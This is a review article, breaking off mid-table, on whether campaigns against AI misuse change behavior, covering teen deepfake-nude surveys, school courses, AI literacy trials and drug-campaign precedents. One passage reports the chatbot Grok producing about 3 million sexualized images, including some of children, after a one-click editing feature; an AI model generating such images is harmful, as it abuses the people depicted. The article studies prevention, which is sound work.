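# Do AI misuse awareness and responsible-use campaigns change behavior?

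## AI misuse campaigns and what counts as a change in behavior

AI misuse means using or building AI in a way that harms others or breaks a rule that applies to the user. Examples include making a fake nude picture of a classmate, handing in a chatbot's essay as one's own where the school forbids it, and selling an app that undresses people in photographs. Trusting a chatbot's wrong answer is a separate problem, over-reliance, which calls for different teaching. Schools, governments, charities and companies now run lessons, online courses and publicity campaigns against misuse. Most are universal programs, which give everyone in the class or workplace the same material regardless of their risk of misusing AI.

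People often know more after awareness and responsible-use campaigns, but their behavior seldom changes much, or nobody measures it. Most of the evidence comes from older programs against drug use, bullying, sexting and cybercrime, because few AI programs have been properly tested yet. Some of those older programs, though well meant, made participants more likely to do what the program warned against.

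Much of the confusion comes from mixing two kinds of result. A proximal outcome is what a program is meant to change first, such as knowledge, attitudes or intentions. A behavioral outcome is what people do afterwards. A quiz at the end of a lesson can measure proximal outcomes but not behavioral ones.

### How common the misuse is

Sexual deepfakes of classmates get the most attention. A deepfake is a photo, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing something they never did. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey ran photos of more than 30 girls through a "nudify" app, which turns an ordinary picture into a fake nude. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a study by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that follows children's media use, includes the case. The case also shows why survey figures on deepfakes differ so widely. A few boys made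 the images, more than 30 girls were targets, and anyone at the school could truthfully say in a survey that they knew of a case.

The newest figures on making deepfakes and being targeted by them come from *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. In November and December 2025, Thorn asked 657 Americans aged 13 to 17 about deepfakes. It recruited them from opt-in survey panels, so they are not a random sample of teenagers. Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,314 teens in fall 2025. The "knows of a case" figures come from two older surveys: Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), with data from fall 2024, and Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel's *In Deep Trouble* (2024), a survey of public high school students for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit.

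| What the teenager reports | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Made a deepfake nude of someone else | 2% | Thorn, late 2025 |
| Made any AI sexual content | 8% | Common Sense Media, fall 2025 |
| Was the target of a deepfake nude | 4% | Thorn, late 2025 |
| Was the target of a deepfake nude | 6% | Thorn, fall 2024 |
| Personally knows a target | 10% | Thorn, fall 2024 |
| Knows someone who made AI sexual content | 13% | Common Sense Media, fall 2025 |
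| Heard of a sexual deepfake linked to their school | 15% | Laird and colleagues, school year 2023–24 |

The 2% and 8% figures are compatible because Thorn asked only about fake nudes of another person, while Common Sense Media asked about all AI sexual content, including pictures of invented characters or of the teenager who made them. Thorn's question is more relevant to a program meant to protect classmates, but its 2% figure is uncertain because it represents only about 13 of 657 teenagers, and Thorn warns that stigma probably keeps some from answering honestly. The surveys also differ on whether girls or boys are more likely to make the images: 3% of girls and 1% of boys in Thorn's sample admitted making a fake nude of another person, compared with 4% of girls and 11% of boys for Common Sense Media's broader category. The fall in targets from 6% to 4% could be due to chance or a change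 in the sample.

Figures also change meaning as journalists repeat them. Duffy wrote for CNN, in *This teen was targeted by deepfake nudes*, that one in eight US teens personally knows a target. That figure covers people aged 13 to 20; among those aged 13 to 17 it is one in ten, as Banerji (2025) reported in *More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets*.

Undisclosed AI work is harder to count because local rules determine whether it is misuse. THE Journal's *Survey* (2025) found that 59% of educators were comfortable with students using AI for schoolwork, and that about half had placed partial bans on it in their classroom, school or district. Asking students whether they have used AI for homework therefore does not measure misuse unless the survey also establishes what each student's teacher allowed.

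The available numbers on harmful tools measure their reach. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reports that four test accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy could use the Apple and Google app stores to get 135 apps able to undress people in photos or put them into sexual videos. Together, those apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. The download total doesn't measure misuse because it includes every user, whatever they wanted the app for. But people chose to build and sell at least 135 of these apps, and lessons for teenagers do not reach those people.

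### What schools teach, and three current programs

In 2024, few students had heard much about deepfakes from their schools. Langreo (2024), in *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit 'Deepfakes.' Are Schools Prepared?*, reported that 19% of students in the CDT survey said their school had explained what deepfakes are, 15% whom to tell about one, and 13% how they affect the person shown. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* reported from the same research that 60% of teachers had not heard of their school sharing any policy on intimate images, real or fake. A year later, 44% of teens surveyed by Common Sense Media said school had taught them "nothing" about identifying fake or AI-generated content, though teaching students to identify fakes is different from teaching them not to make them. In November 2026, Banerji (2026), in *Fake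 AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, reported new survey data showing that many educators still know little about the risk.

General teaching about AI has spread faster. THE Journal's survey found that 64% of teachers discussed responsible AI use with students in 2025, up from 42% a year earlier. *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast* (Langreo, 2025) reports that half of teachers had attended at least one training session on using AI in their work by fall 2025, up eight percentage points in a year. Rubin noted in *Survey* in November 2026 that four in ten teachers still report no training, although 85% of parents in a poll that September wanted schools to teach AI safety.

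The best-known course on deepfakes grew out of the case of Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate at her Texas high school made and shared a fake nude of her. It took nine months to get the images off social media, and she recalls that the school's leaders "were more confused than we were." In January 2026 she helped launch a free online course with Adaptive Security, a cybersecurity firm, and Pathos Consulting Group. The course takes about 17 minutes and is for middle and high school students, parents and staff. According to Duffy, it covers how to recognize deepfakes, deepfake sexual abuse, and sextortion, in which someone blackmails a victim with sexual images. It links to support services and explains how to get images removed. It also explains the penalties under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law that makes sharing such images a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove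 them after notice.

The course aims to tell victims and teachers what to do, which Berry's school clearly did not know, and to deter students who might make such images. These two aims need different evidence. Adaptive Security's chief executive, Brian Long, said students need to learn that this "isn't a prank." This assumes that teenagers make the images because they think it is harmless or legal, which may be true of some of them. The launch coverage does not report whether students who took the course went on to make fewer images.

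Illinois law gave schools until July 1, 2026 to add deepfakes to their cyberbullying policies, set out discipline, and teach students about AI misuse (Banerji, 2026, *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes*). Practice varies by school. *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (Banerji, 2026) describes one principal who covers AI misuse in his back-to-school messages and safety talks. Another wants students to tell each other "we don't do that here" and is preparing a presentation for parents. Kristin Woelfel, a policy counsel at CDT, said that "hopefully" students who hear about the criminal penalties "might be less inclined to do it," and the evidence is similarly tentative.

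Other material is aimed mainly at people who receive an image or appear in one. The Social Institute, a company that advises schools on social media, uses the acronym SHIELD. Hollingsworth (2026) lists the steps in *AP report*: stop and don't forward, huddle with a trusted adult, inform the platform, collect evidence without downloading anything, limit social media access, and direct victims to help. Only the first step restrains misuse. The others might shorten a victim's ordeal without changing the number of images, so an evaluator who counted only new images would miss any such benefit.

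### From a lesson to a deed

A program has to work through several steps to reduce misuse, and a failure at any step can leave behavior unchanged. The person has to receive the lesson (exposure) and learn something from it (knowledge). Their sense of what is normal may then shift, including what they think others do (descriptive norms) and what they think others approve of (injunctive norms). They may also need a skill, such as refusing a friend who asks for a picture, and they have to form an intention to act differently. Finally, they have to act on that intention when they have an opportunity for misuse, such as a moment with a photo and an app at hand.

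Students' exposure to a program can be incomplete even when the program has officially been delivered. For example, a teacher who is short of time may drop the discussion and show only the slides. Evaluators use the word fidelity for how closely delivery matches the design.

Teaching young people that sexual deepfakes cause harm has limited room to change behavior, because most already know it. Banerji reported that more than 80% of the young people in Thorn's 2024 survey recognized that a deepfake nude harms the person in it, and 83% of the students Laird and colleagues surveyed agreed that sharing a fake is as damaging as sharing a real image. In a school of 1,000 teenagers, Thorn's 2% rate implies that about 20 have made a deepfake nude. If those 20 understand the harm as well as their classmates do, about 16 already know it, and a lesson that teaches only this would tell about four of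 them something new. The makers may well understand less than their classmates, which would leave more room for change. Among the teens in Common Sense Media's survey who had seen AI sexual content, 23% thought it less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt."

Survey figures can also distort students' sense of what is normal. In an earlier Thorn survey, 11% of minors thought that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other kids, while only 2% of teens say they have done it. Part of that gap arises because one maker may have dozens of acquaintances, but a student who hears "11%" may still conclude that plenty of people do this.

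Skill matters most for reporting. Only 13% of teens in Common Sense Media's sample would feel comfortable taking disturbing AI content to a school counselor or teacher, and 34% wanted to talk to an adult about AI sexual content but did not know how to begin.

Behavior also depends on opportunity, which most lessons don't address. Of the respondents in Thorn's 2024 survey who had made deepfakes of others, 71% found the tool through social media and 53% through a search engine. The clearest case of ease driving behavior involved Grok, the chatbot built into X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images, including some 23,000 of children, over 11 days after X added a one-click image-editing feature. Users' knowledge and morals probably changed little in that time,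 but making an image took fewer steps. A change like that can outweigh the effect of a good lesson, and closing a loophole can reduce misuse even among people who never had a lesson.

### Reading a trial

Researchers test whether a program changed any step in this chain by comparing people who received it with similar people who did not. Several terms recur in these studies, and the examples here come from one imaginary trial of a deepfake course with 2,000 students.

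| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | An experiment in which chance decides who gets the program | A coin toss sends each student to the course or to an ordinary lesson |
| Control group | The people who do not get the program and so show what would have happened anyway | The 1,000 students in the ordinary lesson |
| Effect size | How far apart the groups end up on a common scale, often the gap between averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) | Quiz averages of 14 and 12 with a standard deviation of 4 give 0.5 |
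| Odds ratio | The odds of an event in the program group divided by the odds in the control group; 1 means no difference | 12 trained and 20 untrained students make an image: (12/988) ÷ (20/980) ≈ 0.6 |
| Confidence interval | The range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, usually at the 95% level | For that odds ratio, about 0.29 to 1.22 |
| Iatrogenic effect | Harm that the program itself causes | The course leads 30 trained students to make an image, against 20 untrained: odds ratio 1.5 |

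The imaginary course looks like a success on the quiz. The group that took it also had 40% fewer makers, but the confidence interval extends past 1, so the data are also consistent with a course that had no effect or made matters slightly worse. When a behavior is rare, even fairly large trials can produce intervals this wide. An increase from 20 makers to 30 would be just as hard to tell from chance, so a modest trial can miss harm as easily as benefit. Real school studies face a further difficulty because students who take the course may share what they learned with students who don't. Researchers therefore often run a cluster randomized trial, which assigns whole classes or schools to the program or the control. Since classmates tend to resemble one another, this usually widens the interval further.

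### Prevention science and the form of a claim

Prevention science, the study of how to stop drug use, violence and similar troubles before they start, has the most practice at these problems. Its professional body, the Society for Prevention Research, publishes standards for deciding what a study has shown. The current version, *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* (Gottfredson, Cook and colleagues, 2015), divides research into stages. An efficacy trial tests whether a program works under good conditions, usually with the researchers closely controlling delivery. An effectiveness trial tests whether it still works in ordinary use, with ordinary teachers. Scale-up is a deliberate effort to take a proven program to more people and places. The earlier standards assumed that a program that passed the first two stages needed no more outcome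 trials, as long as its adopters delivered it faithfully. The 2015 standards dropped that assumption because programs change as they spread, and so does what people would have received without them.

They do not insist on a fixed order, so if the first study of a program looks at a whole population, later ones can go back to the questions that usually come early. That flexibility suits AI misuse, where Illinois went straight to a statewide duty to teach. They also do not treat trials as the only route to change. In their example, tobacco control, warnings about smoking worked alongside advocacy, new laws, lawsuits and help with quitting. A campaign might likewise matter as part of a larger push even if a trial of the campaign alone found little effect.

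They do require a statement of efficacy to say that program X produces outcome Y for population Z at time T in setting S, and it may cover only outcomes that the researchers measured and reported. They also call for program designers to state in advance how the program is supposed to work and when each effect should appear, which in practice means writing down a chain like the one from exposure to conduct.

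Few claims about AI misuse programs specify the program, outcome, population, time and setting. Tech & Learning's *AI Deepfake Explicit Images of Students*, a guide for school leaders, says that prevention programming can reduce future deepfake incidents, but it doesn't specify a program, an age group or a period of time. Berry's course could fairly soon support the narrow claim that a 17-minute online course, taken in class, improves what American high school students know a month later about how to get an image removed. Its makers would like to claim that it reduces the number of students who make or share such images. Testing this would mean counting those students over a school year or more, in schools with and without the course. Even this comparison is awkward in Illinois because every school there had the same deadline, so an evaluator would have to use other states, or Illinois's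 own record before the law, as a control.

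## Lessons on how AI works, fails and should be used

Schools that have to teach students about AI misuse, as every school in Illinois now does, often begin by explaining what a chatbot is, why it makes mistakes and how to get useful work out of it. Educators call this AI literacy. Some definitions of AI literacy include ethics as well as knowing, using and judging AI, but the lessons that researchers have tested often leave ethics out.

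The theory behind these lessons is that people who understand AI will use it well. For example, a student who knows that a chatbot can be confidently wrong should check its answers. Lessons can only reduce misuse, though, if ignorance was causing it. That is plausible when a student doesn't realize that a grammar tool counts as AI under the teacher's rules, but much less so when a boy puts a classmate's photo into a nudify app knowing that she would hate it. Researchers have mostly tested whether the lessons help people deal with wrong answers, so the evidence is far more about over-reliance than misuse.

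### The precedent in drug education

Decades earlier, drug educators also expected that informed teenagers would stay away from drugs, so many school programs taught what each drug was and what it did to the body. Nancy Tobler's *Meta-analysis of 143 Adolescent Drug Prevention Programs* (1986) combined the results of many studies to compare different types of program. Those that taught only facts raised knowledge but did little about drug use. Programs in which teenagers worked with their peers, often on handling social pressure, reduced drug use the most.

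In 2000, Tobler and several colleagues revisited the question by comparing how teachers delivered 207 school programs. Lecture-style programs had small effects on drug use. Interactive programs, in which pupils talked and rehearsed with each other, had larger effects, though the advantage shrank when schools ran them on a large scale.

However, the programs were not randomly assigned to be interactive, and the interactive ones usually taught different things as well, such as how to turn down an offer. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of taking part from the effect of the content. Still, it suggests that talks about how chatbots work will raise quiz scores but leave behavior largely unchanged.

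### Knowledge and stated ethics

Students can feel that they know more about AI after one day of lessons. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*, studied three government high schools where Day of AI Australia, a free classroom program, ran workshops for students aged 12 to 17. They collected 205 surveys before the lessons and 163 afterwards. Students' ratings of their own AI knowledge rose moderately, and the share who knew that Netflix uses AI went from 39% to 66%. But the study had no control group, and because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers could not match each student's answers before and after.

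Self-ratings are also a poor guide to competence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who worked with ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew most about AI overestimated the most. A lesson that raises self-rated literacy might therefore also raise overconfidence.

People can also rate their AI literacy higher without feeling better able to manage their own thinking. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) compared a group that received instruction with a group that learned by doing. Both groups rated their AI literacy higher afterwards, but neither group's ratings of how well they planned and monitored their own work changed reliably.

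Ethics gets less attention than the names of the lessons suggest. The largest trial on ethics, *Promoting Middle School Students' Ethical Awareness of AI*, is a cluster randomized trial of a school workshop with 1,500 middle-school pupils in urban China, presented at a conference in April 2026. It measures ethical awareness, not behavior, and the abstract gives no effect size. Its preliminary findings are that the school principal and students see a critical need for such workshops.

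Other lessons have ethics or responsibility in the title but are evaluated on something else. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, tried out a module on the "responsible use" of chatbots in 11 secondary classrooms. They measured how well pupils wrote prompts (the instructions typed to a chatbot) and how confident pupils felt about using AI to learn. Both improved, but better prompting doesn't necessarily make pupils more honest about using AI.

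### What students do with a chatbot's answers

Some of the best trials show people AI output and record what they do. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short reading lesson. Ten of the 72 Estonian high schools they invited took part, and they analyzed results from 36 final-year students. Of these, 19 were randomly assigned a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to prompt it, and 17 were assigned only a general introduction. The full text took 4.3 minutes to read on average, and the introduction 0.9. The full text left out ethics, which separate guidelines cover.

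Every student then worked on eight math puzzles meant for seventh and eighth graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a real ChatGPT answer, and four of the eight answers were wrong. The students could use ChatGPT's answer or pick their own from a list.

Readers of the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, against 56% in the control group. With so few students, this is weak evidence either way. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages runs from about 27 points lower to 13 points higher, so a useful benefit is still possible. The readers also rejected 37% of the right answers, against 19% in the control group, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in forty if the text had no effect. Overall, the control group correctly judged ChatGPT's answer on 5.0 of the eight puzzles, and the readers on about 4.6.

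The most likely explanation is that the text made students warier of every answer, because knowing that "ChatGPT makes mistakes" doesn't help them spot which answers are wrong. Puppart and Aru doubt this, since general wariness should also have made students accept fewer wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers did drop by seven points, but 36 students are too few to tell whether that drop was real. Wariness might also do less harm outside the experiment. Students who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to choose from a list without it, so anyone who rejected a right answer was bound to get the puzzle wrong, whereas at home they could still have worked it out.

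Other evidence on plain warnings is mixed. Psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify geometric shapes using AI advice that got worse during the experiment. Calls for skepticism tended to lower performance, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a notice from their research center, TRR 318 in Paderborn, Germany. But Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce over-reliance. They suggest that people may trust the simulated AI systems of earlier experiments differently from a chatbot like ChatGPT.

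A longer lesson with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15 in one French middle school. The pupils learned how chatbots generate text and why they fail, and then practiced in small groups. Each group got a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether it would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, workshop pupils and pupils from other classes solved six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils did not know that half of these prompts lacked information the chatbot needed.

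| What pupils did | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a weak suggested prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a good suggested prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Which classes attended the workshop depended on the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, for example in science ability. The analysis also covers only 116 of the 162 pupils who began. Of the 46 who dropped out, 27 had attended the workshop and then missed the test. If they were weaker pupils, their absence made the workshop group's results look better.

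The workshop pupils accepted somewhat fewer prompts of both kinds, so they may also have become warier in general, like the Estonian students. But they did no worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own, presumably because they knew what a replacement had to contain. Control pupils did about four points worse when they replaced a good prompt than when they accepted one. The workshop pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI barely changed after the workshop, and across all 116 pupils, questionnaire scores were unrelated to final scores (a correlation of 0.01). Judged by a survey alone, the workshop would have seemed to do almost nothing.

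In a trial reported in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 American adults either watched a video on the history of AI or played a game in which they acted as a chatbot in training. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or choose a particular hotel. Players scored higher than viewers on an AI literacy questionnaire, though not on its ethics item, and had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (odds ratio 0.58, confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). Fewer players gave in on every task, including the charity appeal, so the game seems to have taught resistance to good causes as well as bad ones.

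Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, found a more selective effect among Australian adults without university degrees. Some participants saw a short animation or a set of images that distinguished risky from low-risk health questions to ask ChatGPT. Intention to ask risky questions averaged 2.4 on a five-point scale with the animation and 2.7 with the images, against 3.1 in the control group. Intention to ask low-risk questions did not change. The trial measured only intentions, so whether the participants' later questions changed is unknown.

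### Encouragement, guidance and grades

*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026), a discussion paper from the labor economics network IZA, studies getting students to use AI separately from teaching them how to use it. Sebastian Gallegos, an economist in Chile, built a study assistant inside ChatGPT from ten semesters of materials for an econometrics course, then ran two randomized trials in that course in late 2025.

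Before the midterm exam, a third of the students received three emails that introduced the assistant and encouraged them to use it. Among the 303 students in the analysis, the emails raised reported use by 11 percentage points, from 51%. Midterm grades rose by 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Before the final exam, Gallegos again randomly assigned about half the students to receive three emails on how to study with the assistant. The emails advised students to have it act as a tutor that reasons step by step and to verify its answers, and included prompts for generating practice questions and feedback. Final exam results in this group of 289 rose by about 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The share who passed rose by about 12 percentage points from 65%. Among business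 students, whose exam had two parts, the gain came from open questions that required reasoning, and multiple-choice scores did not change.

The figures are too uncertain to show that guidance works and encouragement doesn't, though Gallegos leans toward that conclusion. The two effects differ by about 0.17 standard deviations, and the uncertainty around that difference is nearly as large as the difference itself. The final exam also mattered more to students than the midterm, so they may have paid more attention to the emails. The solid finding is that cheap, specific advice about studying with AI improved results on a hard exam. The advice may have been somewhat more effective than the measured effect, because 17% of the students who were not sent it heard it from classmates.

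More elaborate teaching gave students a skill that had no visible effect on their grades. *Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction* (Xiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied a compulsory session called the "Ethical Use of AI for Learning Lab" in an introductory programming course at a North American university. An early version of the paper reports 979 randomized students and the current one 1,024, but both analyze the 431 who completed every stage. Four groups learned to ask a chatbot for tutoring instead of solutions, for example by telling it not to give the full code.

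| Lesson | Typical time | Gain straight after | Gain six weeks later | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points | 67% |
| Reading worked examples | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points | 71% |
| Choosing the parts of a good prompt | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points | 69% |
| Choosing the parts, then writing prompts with automated feedback | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points | 71% |

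The gains are in points on a 100-point scale for prompt quality, from a starting score of about 24. The differences in exam results could be due to chance. Every group had a lesson, so the trial can't show whether any of the four lessons improved exam results compared with no lesson. The marking scheme for prompts came from the same framework as the lessons, which favors the longer lessons.

The larger problem, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, is that students wrote these prompts because a test required them to. A student who can write a good request for hints may still ask for the finished code when a deadline is close. Students who had done the most demanding lesson reported using tutor-style prompts about as often as those who had read two sentences.

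### Why a procedure may do better than a fact

The lessons that changed students' behavior told them what to do at a moment they could recognize. In the French workshop, pupils learned to stop at a prompt and ask whether it contained what the chatbot needed. In Chile, students had prompts to paste in before an exam. The Estonian text also included tips, but students read them once and never tried them out. Afterwards, they and the control group both spent about a minute and a half on each decision, so the extra knowledge apparently didn't change how they worked.

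The hard part for a student who knows a general fact is noticing that it applies, working out what follows from it and then doing it, usually when the easy option is one click away. Practice can teach those steps in advance. Clerc and colleagues found some evidence of this. The workshop pupils were not reliably better at telling weak prompts from good ones, but they more often did something about a weak one. Tobler's interactive drug programs also fit this explanation.

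Lesson length could also explain the difference in results. The French workshop lasted two hours and the Estonian text took about four minutes, and a four-minute drill might have failed too. Xiao and colleagues report that time did not account for the differences between their groups, but their longer lessons also covered more material. In their trial, even the reminder had a small effect that lasted six weeks, so a well-aimed sentence can have some effect.

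A fair test would give each group the same teaching time and add a procedure for some. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes such a trial with 480 vocational students in 24 classes in China. All of them took the same career-planning lessons for the same number of hours. Half the classes also practiced a five-step decision routine, with prompts that faded over four weekly sessions, and half had access to a chatbot. The main outcomes include whether students relied on good AI advice and rejected bad advice after the prompts were gone. The trial is complete, but its registry entry gives no results. Xiong registered it only after it had ended, so readers can't check the analysis against a plan published beforehand.

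### Cheating, disclosure and fakes

None of these trials counted students who cheated with AI, hid their use of it or made a harmful fake. In each of the main school and university studies, even the outcome closest to misuse is not a close measure of it. One study in the table, *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (Dickey, Kuperus and colleagues, 2025), surveyed about 800 students at an American university before and after a lab on using AI in programming courses.

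| Study | Last measurement | Outcome nearest to misuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergh and colleagues | Same day | Making or sharing deepfakes | Figures from before the lessons only |
| Puppart and Aru | Same sitting | Accepting a wrong answer | 49% against 56%; could be chance |
| Dickey and colleagues | Just after the lab | Self-reported AI use on homework | No change |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two days later | Accepting a weak prompt | 52% against 67% |
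| Gallegos | Final exam | Self-reported use of the assistant as a tutor | Top rating up 12 points |
| Xiao and colleagues | Six weeks later | Self-reported use of tutor-style prompts | More than weekly in every group |
| *Promoting Middle School Students' Ethical Awareness of AI* | Not stated | Ethical awareness | No effect size in the abstract |

The survey in the Australian workshops came closest to measuring a change in behavior. Before the lessons, 7.3% of pupils said they had made a deepfake and 18.5% said they had shared one. The survey asked about deepfakes of every kind, so these figures include jokes about politicians as well as abuse of classmates. Repeating the questions that afternoon would not have shown any change, because they asked whether pupils had ever made or shared a deepfake. A follow-up some months later would have been informative, but it would have had to separate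 pupils by what they were taught. After two opening lessons, some groups had lessons on safety and misinformation and others had one on careers, depending on their school's schedule.

Trials in progress will not fill the gap. Chen and colleagues (2026) registered a trial of a single 45-minute lesson with about 3,000 Chinese pupils in 60 classes, described in *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*. The researchers will pay small rewards for tasks such as fact-checking AI output, which is a better measure than a questionnaire, and will repeat the tests after three months. *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, an American laboratory experiment due to end in December 2026, compares learning among students with no AI, with AI, with AI and training, and with AI, training and incentives.

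The evidence on disclosure comes from teachers' accounts of their own courses. One teacher, writing in *AIDetection* (2025), allowed AI in essays as long as students acknowledged it, but most ignored the condition. The teacher then quizzed the class on which scenarios required an acknowledgment and showed students the right answer when they missed one. Most struggled even with obvious cases. Many regarded the AI features of Grammarly, a writing aid, as just text editing and thought Google's AI summaries fell outside the rule. Students who had used AI without acknowledging it had to email the teacher with the details, and they acknowledged it correctly in later essays.

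The quiz is a good example of teaching a procedure, since students practiced applying the rule to cases. But they had also just learned that the teacher could spot undisclosed AI use, because everyone the teacher had flagged turned out to have used it. Either could explain the improvement, and there was no comparison class.

*Designing for Honest AI Use*, from Virginia Tech, describes a course with worse results. Students had to disclose their AI use, but some hid it, and some of those cases went forward as academic misconduct. The instructor concluded that many students lacked a clear way to decide when AI was helping them learn, and that a disclosure rule needs to be paired with teaching.

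Literacy lessons can correct confusion about the rules. *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (2026), a review of 16 publications, links the risk of cheating to vague guidance, visible use by other students, heavy pressure and the belief that AI is a legitimate substitute for difficult thinking. A clear lesson on the rules could help with vague guidance and perhaps with the belief, but it would not change the pressure or other students' use of AI. Lessons about deepfake nudes have less confusion to correct, because most young people already know that the images do harm.

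### Whether lessons can increase misuse

A lesson that makes students more comfortable with AI may lead more of them to use it, and some of the new users will misuse it. Kapoor (2026), in the Berkeley News article *The largest study of AI use by undergrads is in*, described a spring 2024 survey of American undergraduates. About two-thirds had used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users said they had cheated with it. Kapoor wrote that students who used AI more were more likely to cheat with it. This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, since a student who is ready to cheat has more reason to use AI.

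Suppose the correlation is partly causal and a campus campaign raises use by 11 points, as the emails in Chile did. Out of 100 students, the number of users would rise from 67 to 78. If 9% of users cheat both before and after the campaign, the number of cheaters would rise from about six to about seven. To keep the number of cheaters the same, the campaign would have to cut the rate among users to about 7.7%. People who start using AI because a teacher suggested it may cheat less than those who sought it out, in which case the increase would be smaller.

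The direct evidence on use is mixed. After the programming lab, students told Dickey and colleagues that they were more open to getting help from AI with homework and more comfortable with it. They reported using it no more on homework and projects than before, but more for finding errors in code. The researchers ran the second survey immediately after the lab, though, so new habits had little time to show. In Chile, both sets of emails increased reported use of the course's own assistant, but the guidance emails did not change the use of AI tools in general, which 95% of the control group already used for studying. Where nearly everyone uses AI, a lesson can hardly add users, and the risk is that it makes existing users more capable of misuse.

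The effect also depends on what the lesson encourages. Intentions to ask risky questions fell after the Australian health materials told people when to hold back, while use rose after the Chilean midterm emails invited students to use AI. Many school lessons do both, demonstrating what AI can do and then warning about its dangers, and nobody has measured which part students act on.

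## Warnings about harm and punishment, and the impression that everyone does it

Many school lessons on AI end with a warning, and researchers have studied warnings for longer than they have studied lessons on how AI works. For decades governments have told teenagers not to take drugs, smoke or break the law, and researchers followed some of those teenagers for years to see what they did. Warnings that emphasize harm and punishment have mostly had less effect than hoped, and a few seem to have made behavior worse.

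### The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign

The largest example is the US National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which Congress began funding in 1998. The White House's drug policy office ran the campaign, buying advertising on television and radio and in magazines, cinemas and schools to reach children aged 9 to 18 and their parents. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) reports that the campaign cost nearly $1 billion through 2004. *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reports $1.225 billion in appropriations for the same years.

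The office bought enough airtime and ad space for the average young person to see or hear 2.5 of its ads a week. The early ads covered how to refuse drugs, the good things in life that don't involve them, and the harm they do. Interim results showed no benefit, so in October 2002 the office shifted its main audience from 11-to-14-year-olds to 14-to-16-year-olds and concentrated on the harms of marijuana. Through 2003, almost every youth ad it ran on television and radio was about those harms.

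*Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006) used a national survey in which interviewers visited young people at home up to four times between November 1999 and June 2004. They interviewed 8,117 young people in the first round and 5,126 in the fourth. For sensitive questions, the young people listened through headphones and answered on a touch screen so that their parents could not overhear.

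The researchers measured general exposure by asking young people how often they had recently seen or heard anti-drug ads anywhere. To measure specific exposure, they played campaign ads that had aired in the previous two months on a laptop, and asked whether the young people remembered each one and how often they had come across it. From mid-2001 they also included an ad that had never aired, or had aired only for parents, to check for false memories. Both measures still depend on memory, and people remember best what already interests them.

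The campaign reached its audience. The share of youths who recalled seeing its television ads at least weekly doubled from 37% in 2000 to 74% in early 2004. By then 89% recognized its slogan, and youths on average rated the ads as convincing and attention-getting. But the share who had used marijuana in the past year was 17.1% in 2000 and 16.7% in early 2004, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Past-month use rose until 2002 and then fell, but another national survey showed use falling before this phase of the campaign began, so the fall is poor evidence that the ads worked.

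The researchers then grouped young people who had never used marijuana by how many of the campaign's television ads they recalled at one interview. They compared the groups' answers at the next interview, usually about a year later, after adjusting for many differences in background.

| At the next interview | Recalled under 1 ad a month | 1 to 3 | 4 to 11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
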